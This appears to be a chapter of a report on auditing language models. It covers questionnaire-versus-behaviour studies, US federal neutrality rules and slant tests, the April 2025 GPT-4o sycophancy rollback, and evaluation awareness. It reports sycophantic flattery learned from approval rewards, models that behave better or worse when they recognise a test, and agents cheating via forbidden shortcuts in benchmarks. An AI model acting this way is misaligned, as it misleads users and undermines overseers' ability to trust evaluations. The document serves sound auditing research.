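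The questionnaire's failure to predict guardedness is the most informative, because people's ratings of that trait were the most reliable of the five. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Using the questionnaire to choose a cautious model would have worked slightly worse than choosing at random.

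The raters agreed well enough for correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78 to be possible, and correcting for their disagreements left the correlations for four of the five qualities between −0.18 and 0.26. Poor ratings are therefore unlikely to be hiding a strong link for those four, though 20 requests may not bring out every habit. The format of the questions may also be part of the problem. Contreras also described situations and asked the models to choose among four responses, and these answers ranked the models in an order unrelated to their order on the rating scales.

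For responsiveness, the models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by language models and 0.18 with ratings by people. An auditor who used only language models as judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked. The evidence for the difference is a single statistical test with a p-value of 0.04, which is a reason to include human raters but doesn't establish that model judges are flawed.

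### Sexism, racism and everyday advice

Misleading scores could do more harm on questionnaires about prejudice, since a good score might help a biased product get approved. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and matched each test with a task that people use chatbots for.

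To test for sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations. They then counted words that earlier studies had linked to gender stereotypes, such as "leader" and "warm". To test for racism, they ran a paired test in which a user who was either Black or white asked which neighbourhoods to move to in ten American cities. They compared the recommended neighbourhoods on income, unemployment and five other indicators. To test morality, they asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas and used GPT-4o to judge which values the advice supported.

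The tests looked sound when compared with one another, because models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. The correlations were negative for both sexism and racism, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worse. Within a model family, larger models tended to score better on the racism test but steer Black users more towards poorer neighbourhoods.

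Jung and colleagues think that blunt questionnaire items such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. A model can reject that statement and still write a letter that praises a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit" where it would have praised a man's leadership.

The sexism result is less reliable than the racism result because the researchers' method of counting words has a flaw that the housing test doesn't. Their list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about a woman will usually score higher than the same letter about a man. A model that repeats the candidate's name will also look less sexist than one that uses pronouns.

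*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same gap in broader values, such as security and achievement, and in the Big Five personality traits. The study used 104 real questions from chatbot users and people seeking advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how well each reply matched their own thinking and filled in questionnaires. Their answers linked the replies to particular values and traits. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each reply was for eight open models, then ranked the values and traits by the probability of the replies linked to them.

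| What they compared | Average rank correlation, values | Average rank correlation, Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| A long and a short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| The long questionnaire and the replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| The short questionnaire and the replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Scores on two questionnaires matched each other far better than either set matched the replies. In people, however, questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, even among participants whose data was not used to link replies to traits. It is therefore reasonable to look for these values in the replies.

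The probability a model gives to a prepared reply is only a stand-in for what it would write by itself, though the prepared replies were plausible. When the researchers mixed the five prepared replies with ten that the model had written, the most probable prepared reply typically ranked fourth of the fifteen. A ranking of only five traits is also very unstable, and correlations with the replies ranged from −0.80 to 0.90 for individual models.

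Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to items whose purpose is obvious. A model can recognise an item about kindness, for example, and give the approved answer each time. When the researchers reworded the items to hide their purpose, the models' answers became less consistent.

### Treatments that models rate and treatments they recommend

Questions about a concrete case are better predictors of what a model does. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited the mental health treatments that 41 models recommend. The researchers wrote 19 cases, such as depression, panic disorder and recent bereavement, each in three versions told by a clinician, a relative and the person affected. Each case ended with an open question about what the model would recommend, or with a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. The models gave 35,055 free-text answers.

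In separate conversations, 29 of the models read the same cases and rated each treatment on a list as a first choice, from −3 to +3. The lists had 343 options altogether, including discredited ones such as lobotomy.

The ratings largely matched what the models recommended unprompted. Of the 239 treatments that came up in at least 5% of replies to the open question for a case, only eight had an average rating below zero. When the question named a type of treatment, 136 of 777 did, and over half of those 136 were procedures. Between 0 and 7% of each model's recommendations in answer to the open question were for treatments that the same model had rated below zero.

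Most of the exceptions can be explained without assuming that the models were inconsistent. For example, the models gave deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder an average rating of −1.8, yet recommended it in 95% of answers to the question about procedures. Nearly all of these answers reserved it for patients whom other treatments had failed, while the rating scale covered only first choices. Across whole lists, the typical rank correlation between ratings and recommendations was 0.57, though options like lobotomy make a high correlation easier to reach because models rate them badly and don't recommend them.

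Models could rate a treatment highly for a group of users and still not mention it to them. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked the open question, the models recommended it to 92% of clinicians, 36% of relatives and 18% of patients. Yet 20 of the models that never mentioned it to patients gave it an average rating of +2.2 for patients, slightly higher than for clinicians. An auditor who saw only the ratings would have concluded that these models treat patients and clinicians alike.

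The clinicians' versions always named the diagnosis, and most of the patients' versions did not, which may partly explain why the recommendations differed. This can't explain why the ratings stayed high, because the models rated the drug after reading the same text. A model answering freely has to come up with an option that a list would have given it.

Flathers and colleagues tested models through their APIs, so the chatbots people use may answer differently. They also had no answer key, so they could measure whether the models were consistent but not whether the advice was good. The ratings may have been more consistent with behaviour than the self-reports in the other studies because rating a drug for a case takes the same judgement as answering freely. The model has to assess the case, whereas to rate its own caution it only has to describe itself.

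### When an auditor can rely on the answers

Sometimes a model's answer about itself is the behaviour being audited. If customers ask a bank's chatbot whether it earns commission on the products it suggests, the auditor needs to know what the chatbot replies and whether the reply is true.

A model's self-report can be used to predict its behaviour once someone has compared the two for that model and task, in separate conversations. Llama 3.3 70B's answers about reporting its confidence passed such a comparison, so a developer choosing among many system prompts could use the 13 statements to decide which to test first. The comparison has to be repeated for each new model, even one from the same company. On the honesty task, within one conversation, the correlation between self-report and behaviour was 0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

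Ratings of concrete options can also help an auditor decide what to test. If a model gives a dangerous treatment a high score, the auditor has good reason to test whether it recommends that treatment to patients. A low score is weaker evidence that it won't, because when users ask about a type of treatment, models do recommend options they rate below zero.

Auditors should judge sycophancy, prejudice and caution only by observed behaviour, because the evidence for self-reports on these traits is poor and developers train models to say the right thing about all three. A buyer should therefore disregard a supplier's good score on a sexism questionnaire, but give considerable weight to a paired test of the letters or summaries the supplier's product writes.

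Self-reports also save less money than one might expect. Kocielnik and colleagues made about 103,000 calls to models in their main experiment, including all the behavioural tasks, at a cost of about $200. Flathers and colleagues left 12 models out of the rating exercise partly to save money, because rating a whole list requires a much longer answer than giving advice. Most of the effort in a behavioural test goes into designing tasks that resemble real use, and an auditor needs those tasks anyway to check whether a questionnaire predicts behaviour.

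## Political neutrality as a condition of sale to the US government

On 23 July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The government then had to decide what evidence of neutrality to ask sellers for. Officials spent more than a year turning the order into contract terms. Those terms now allow the government to test a model for political slant and stop using it, but it is still unclear what such a test would measure.

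### From the executive order to the contract

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets two principles for language models sold to the US government. Under the truth-seeking principle, models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the neutrality principle, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

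Auditors can't judge a developer's compliance from a model's outputs alone. Outputs can show a political lean, but auditors need evidence such as training instructions or internal documents to show that the developer intended it, and an unintended lean isn't clearly a breach. Trump also told the Office of Management and Budget to let vendors comply by disclosing ideological judgments, for example in a published system prompt, so a model with an openly declared lean might be acceptable.

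The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model. He repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI". The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

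The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, then wrote a standard clause. Its March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of forbidden dogma but gave no criteria for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. A second draft in June drew more than 75 comments. The final version took effect on 19 October, and GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

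GSA removed most of the political language, including the ban on encoding partisan judgments. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

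| Source of the duty | What the vendor must show or do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office, every purchase | Provide a policy on acceptable use, a summary document about the model, system or data, user guides, and a contact for complaints about biased outputs | The agency reads the documents |
| Budget office, if the agency wants more | Provide details of training, system prompts and filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests | The agency reads the documents, but the vendor runs the tests |
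| GSA clause | Make reasonable efforts, supply documents and testing methods on request, and report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias | The government may run its own tests |

A vendor can meet the budget office's minimum requirements without measuring political slant. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to revise those contracts only where practicable, but must do so before extending them. Resellers may also have little information to provide, because the company that trained the model decides how much to tell them.

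The penalties are fairly serious. The government can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas under the June draft a suspension would have lasted only until the vendor fixed the problem. If an agency ends a contract because of a breach, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system, which GSA capped at 25% of the order's value.

The Pentagon issued its own instructions on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that help staff choose which documents to request, tell bidders what to submit and write the principles into the contract. Staff can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so two military buyers may ask for different evidence about the same model.

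### What agencies do with the models

GSA's clause covers chatbots, agents and tools for writing documents. Political neutrality matters much more in some of these uses than in others. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking is likely to be more relevant than neutrality. Agencies may also use AI to compare bids from companies, and no federal acquisition rule governs how they do it, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

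Slant could do more damage when agencies use AI to write regulations. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to pick out federal rules for repeal. The housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that critics worry AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

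Federal agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones. An agency might use a model to summarise 500 comments, 300 for the rule and 200 against. An auditor could reverse the position in every comment, run the summary again and check whether the minority's arguments get the same space both times. The result would be much more informative about this use than the opinions the model expresses on abortion or taxes, which most published tests of slant are designed to measure.

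### Forcing the model to choose

The oldest way to measure slant is a political questionnaire. A tester might write:

*Answer with one option only: strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. "The government should raise the minimum wage."*

The tester scores each answer from −2 (most left-wing) to +2 (most right-wing), then averages the scores over all the statements. "Agree" would count as −1 here. If the model also agreed that the government should cut business taxes, that answer would count as +1 and the average would be 0. A model whose left-wing and right-wing opinions cancel out therefore gets the same average as a model with no lean on either question.

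The 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues reworded statements from a political questionnaire and also compared forced choices with free answers. The models' positions changed when they could answer freely. A free answer can give arguments on both sides, attach a condition or decline to take a position. The questionnaire rules these out, so a reply like "it depends on local wages" must become "agree" or "disagree", and a small change in wording may determine which.

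Response bias adds another error, because a model that tends to agree with statements will look left-wing on a questionnaire where most statements are left-wing. Even without these problems, the score would be of little use to a federal buyer, because few officials need a model to answer questionnaires.

### Mirrored requests

A better match for office work is to ask for the same task from opposite political sides. This is a kind of paired test, like the one on care records, and Vought suggests it as an example of a bias evaluation. For instance:

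*Write a 200-word letter urging a senator to support stricter gun laws.*

*Write a 200-word letter urging a senator to oppose stricter gun laws.*

A grader reads both letters and decides whether the model put equal effort into them. One letter might be shorter, have weaker arguments or end with a warning that the other lacks. The main score is the share of pairs with equal treatment, but the direction of the unequal pairs matters too. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs are equal, 15 favour the left and 5 favour the right. The score is 80%, with a net lean of 10 points to the left. If the model had no lean, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

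In November 2025, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests covered nine kinds of task, from essays to humour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
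| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four models are so close that their order means little, especially because pairs on the same topic are not independent. Llama 4's gap is far too large to dismiss for the same reason. The percentages don't show which side a model favours, so a model at 95% could favour the same side in all the remaining pairs.

A model that refused every political request would treat both sides equally but would be useless, so Anthropic measured refusals separately. Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests and Opus 4.1 refused 5%. Anthropic released the test for others to use and ran it again on Claude Opus 4.5 later that month.

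OpenAI had published a somewhat different test in October 2025, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging in tone from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

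OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. Anthropic's test compares two answers with each other, but OpenAI's compares each answer with the company's own written standard of objectivity, so a reader who rejects that standard has less reason to accept the score.

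OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. This figure understates how often political replies are biased, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of replies were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. Across all replies, the estimate allows for up to 100,000 biased ones per billion.

### When a model grades the answers

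Both companies used language models to grade answers because people could not read thousands of them quickly. The grader may share the faults of the model it grades. If both learned from similar text that one side's arguments sound more reasonable, the grader may fail to flag answers that favour that side.

Anthropic checked this by having other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of them and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders agreed with one another on 85%. If most pairs are even-handed, graders would often agree by chance. For example, two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 92% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.56.

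The human graders disagreed more, but some of that may be political disagreement about what counts as fair, which a test of neutrality should detect. A government that runs automated assessments for "ideological content" will have the same problem because it must also choose a grader. It could have Democrats and Republicans grade a random sample of the answers and report how far the automated grades differ from each group's.

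### Ratings by people of different parties

Another approach is to leave the judgement of slant to the public. A tester gives the model a question such as:

*Should the government raise the minimum wage?*

Democrats and Republicans then read the answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rate it from −2 (strongly favours the left) to +2 (strongly favours the right). The tester averages the ratings within each party before combining them, so a sample with too many Democrats doesn't skew the result.

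For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans about the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans and Democrats both saw a slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted.

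Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-wing slant in the answers, so partisanship is a much weaker explanation than it would be if only Republicans had seen it. Supporters of both sides often see the same news report as biased against them, but here Democrats saw a slant that favoured their own side.

The tester still has to choose a rule for judging neutrality from the ratings. In this invented example, which answer counts as more neutral depends on which rule in the last two columns the tester uses.

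| | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating | Average | Total slant seen, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Answer A looks fair to Democrats and mildly left-wing to Republicans. Answer B has an average perceived slant of zero because each party thinks it favours the other. A buyer would prefer B if the goal is an average of zero, but A if the goal is for people to see as little slant as possible.

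Ratings also measure raters' impressions of an answer rather than its accuracy. If one party disputes a well-established fact, its supporters may rate an accurate answer as slanted. A vendor could then improve the rating by making the model vaguer about the evidence, which would depart from the truth-seeking principle.

### Detecting a change without defining neutrality

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, avoid the question of where neutral lies. Their method tests only whether a system's answers on a topic have changed, for instance because the provider has rewritten the system prompt. It needs no access beyond the outputs:

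1. Write a few open questions about the topic, put each to the system several times and keep the answers as a baseline.
2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists within each batch.
4. Measure how similar the two averages are.
5. For each question, mix the answers from both batches, split them at random into two new batches and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
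6. Report a change if fewer than 5% of the random splits are at least as dissimilar as the real batches.

The random splits show how much two batches differ by chance. If *c* of *N* random splits are at least as dissimilar as the real pair, the p-value is *c* / *N*.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. In one experiment, they added a religious belief to the system prompt. In another, the prompt gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this, while the questions covered politics in general. A third experiment used Grok 4's real system prompt. Across all the experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 changes and wrongly reported a change in 5 of 196 cases where the prompt had stayed the same.

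These results show that the method can detect hidden steering that a casual user might miss, but not that it can tell political steering from other changes. In the unchanged cases, both batches came from the same system prompt, so the experiments didn't test whether a harmless edit, such as asking for shorter answers, would also trigger an alarm. A person would still have to read the answers to see what had changed and in which direction. The method also can't detect a slant that was already in the baseline.

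The test would be quite well suited to checking one part of GSA's clause, the vendor's duty to report changes that increase bias. An agency could store a baseline when it accepts a model and test again each week. With the 5% threshold, 52 weekly tests of an unchanged model would produce two or three false alarms on average, with about a 93% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

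### The dispute over the standard

Supporters of the rule argue that the government shouldn't pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to a political agenda. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, said the agency was looking for "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias", as FedScoop reported in August 2025. In Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), one specialist praised the budget office's guidance for resting on "enforceable governance".

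Officials of either party would have reason to object if a model consistently wrote better letters for the other side. This is a good argument for testing whether models treat both sides equally, but a much weaker one for letting an administration decide which ideas count as ideology.

Vendors object mainly to taking responsibility for things they can't control or predict. A company that builds a product on another firm's model can't retrain that model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement set out the contractors' case in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes the coalition as saying that contractors in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells data software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw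 the rule.

The June draft also let the government test models unannounced with undisclosed benchmarks, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The software industry group BSA asked for "widely available evaluation methods" instead. The government has a reason for some secrecy, because developers can train a model to pass a test if they know the questions.

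Civil liberties groups argue that the standard is itself political. In a joint comment from April 2026, EFF, a digital rights organisation, and three other groups accused the administration of trying to "weaponize the federal procurement process" to influence AI companies. The order partly supports their argument, because its definition of DEI includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". The extent to which either exists is partly an empirical question, so a tester who marked every mention of them as ideological would be taking a side in a dispute about evidence.

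The definition could also discourage useful tests. Baker Botts warned that, under the March draft, officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as forbidden ideological content, even though some state laws increasingly require them. A vendor might then hesitate to look for differences like those between Gemma's summaries of men's and women's care needs.

The final clause addressed many of these objections. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new version left less room for political misuse, but that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry, EFF's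 legal director, said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

### Equal treatment and the neutral point

A well-designed test can show whether a model treats mirrored requests differently. If it writes a full letter for stricter gun laws but refuses to write one against them, people of any party can see the difference. Whether a difference is unfair is a matter of judgment, because somebody has to decide which pairs of requests really are mirror images. For example, a model asked to argue that vaccines cause autism, and then that they don't, should not give both claims equal support, because the evidence is not equal.

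Measurement also can't determine what counts as neutral when a model has to describe an issue in its own words. The midpoint between the two parties' programmes is one candidate, but it moves whenever a party changes its position, even if the facts stay the same. The average voter's opinion is another, but it may be wrong on factual questions. Experts' views suit factual questions better but can't settle how to weigh liberty against safety. A model could avoid taking positions, but it would still have to choose which facts to mention first.

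The Dutch test of voting advice avoided much of this difficulty because researchers could compare the chatbots with voters' stated views and published guides. A federal agency has no such guide for an essay on immigration. It could still require models to treat an agreed set of mirrored requests equally, and have people from both parties approve the set before anyone sees a model's answers.

GSA could use its coming rulemaking to publish the neutrality test's method, grader and passing score, and keep only the questions secret. Vendors would then know what they were agreeing to, and an administration that wanted a different definition of neutrality would have to change it publicly.

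## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: behaviour that release tests missed

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was then OpenAI's most widely used model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update after about four days.

OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, blaming the behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gave far more detail about training and testing. Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

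### How user approval entered the training

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the high-rated ones more likely. The signals assess qualities such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and each signal has its own weight.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

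An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the candid reply. If approval gets 40% of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training favours flattery. The flattering reply scores higher whenever approval has more than a third of the weight.

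OpenAI did not publish its real weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training runs that left out one change at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

### Why the update passed

Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, on maths, coding, general usefulness and personality. The results "generally looked good". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

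OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. But the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just started using as a reward signal in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that measure, so the good result was weak evidence that the new version gave better answers. The test also couldn't show how users would feel about the advice a month later.

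Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, came closest to finding the fault. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose favourable metrics over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The decision to release the update is easier to understand than the lack of a sycophancy test. A company that cancelled every release over a vague impression would rarely release anything, but a basic sycophancy test takes little effort. The paired disputes that Wang and colleagues later used would have been enough. Suppose that, across 400 disputes, the old model had sided with the writer both times in 30% and the new model in 45%. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 percentage points, so a 15-point gap would be very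 unlikely to arise by chance.

### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT users got from GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The old version for some, the new version for others |
| Friday 25 April | The new version for everyone |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | The old version again, in stages over about 24 hours |

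*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes fawning replies from GPT-4o even where the context did not call for agreement. OpenAI saw mental health risks in a model that validated people's doubts and reinforced their negative emotions. The company had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to let users choose from several default personalities. This may suit users, but auditors would have to test each personality as a separate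 configuration.

Sycophancy is hard to look up in OpenAI's later safety documents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, has sections on hallucinations, deceiving users and simulated mental health conversations, but no heading in its first nine chapters mentions sycophancy. Other sections may include tests of it.

Kocielnik et al. and Wang et al. both found plenty of sycophancy in models newer than GPT-4o, but neither study measured its effect on users. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people with a real dispute to a flattering or a candid version of the same chatbot, then comparing how many in each group had apologised or made up a few weeks later.

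### Keeping track of versions

A tester who recorded only "GPT-4o, April 2025" could have meant any of the configurations in the table. Many providers give versions fixed, dated names so that an auditor can later put the same questions to the same model. According to deeplearning.ai's article, the faulty version was gpt-4o-2025-04-25 and its replacement was gpt-4o-2024-11-20. OpenAI's two accounts don't confirm these names.

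A fixed model name identifies the model but not the rest of the product. OpenAI's first repair, on the Sunday night, changed only the system prompt. Auditors should therefore record the time, the interface, and the account's settings and memory as well as the model name, and they should keep the full answers.

Even a current model name can cover several versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two models in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, is a new safety report for an update to both. Tests may also use different settings from the ones a user chooses. For *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and its capability tests at the highest. The safety results therefore don't directly describe what users get when they ask the model to think for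 longer.

One outside audit was partly out of date before the model went on sale. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. With the product's outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused all of them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The low refusal rate therefore applied only to one variant in one configuration, which was not the product that went on sale on 17 November.

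Published results can also change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI altered several benchmark figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after first posting it on 3 September. Some new figures were better for Astra, and some were worse for models from its rival Anthropic. Anyone who cites such a figure should keep a dated copy. The safety report for the same model has a dated change log, which is a much better practice.

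How often to repeat a test depends on how long a fault might last. All ChatGPT users had the sycophantic GPT-4o for about four days, including the rollback. A weekly test would have had about a 57% chance (4/7) of falling in that period, and a monthly test about 13%. Only a test run at least every four days would have been sure to fall in it.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores are a sign of losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but the scores alone can't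 show how much of the good behaviour depends on test recognition.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test runs, a model recognises the test in 800 and never misbehaves in those runs. It misbehaves in 20 of the other 200. Its overall failure rate is 2%, but its failure rate when it doesn't recognise the test is 10%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, 10% is the better prediction of its failure rate there.

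In practice, auditors can't cleanly separate the runs in which a model detects a test from those in which it doesn't. A model may detect a test without writing that it has, and the runs in which it doesn't detect one may also involve easier or more ordinary tasks.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 and found internal activity linking awareness of a test to something the model did in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

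In an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour then increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Test recognition therefore explained only some of the improvement over those models. An auditor who sees only outputs can't run this experiment.

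Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of the test's purpose.

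Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real purpose or a false one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model that thinks a safety test is measuring whether it can finish the job may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use, so an auditor can't correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

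*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that seems to conflict with this. The test offered two Anthropic models a forbidden shortcut. When the experimenter added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. But that line also hints at the test's purpose, which may be why it had an effect where a bare mention of an evaluation did not.

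The result is tentative, as peralice says, and covers only one change to the prompt, the one peralice considered the most telling of those in an earlier post. That post, about models whose cheating did not respond to such cues, was only four days old, which is another example of how quickly findings become outdated.

### Measuring behaviour in real use

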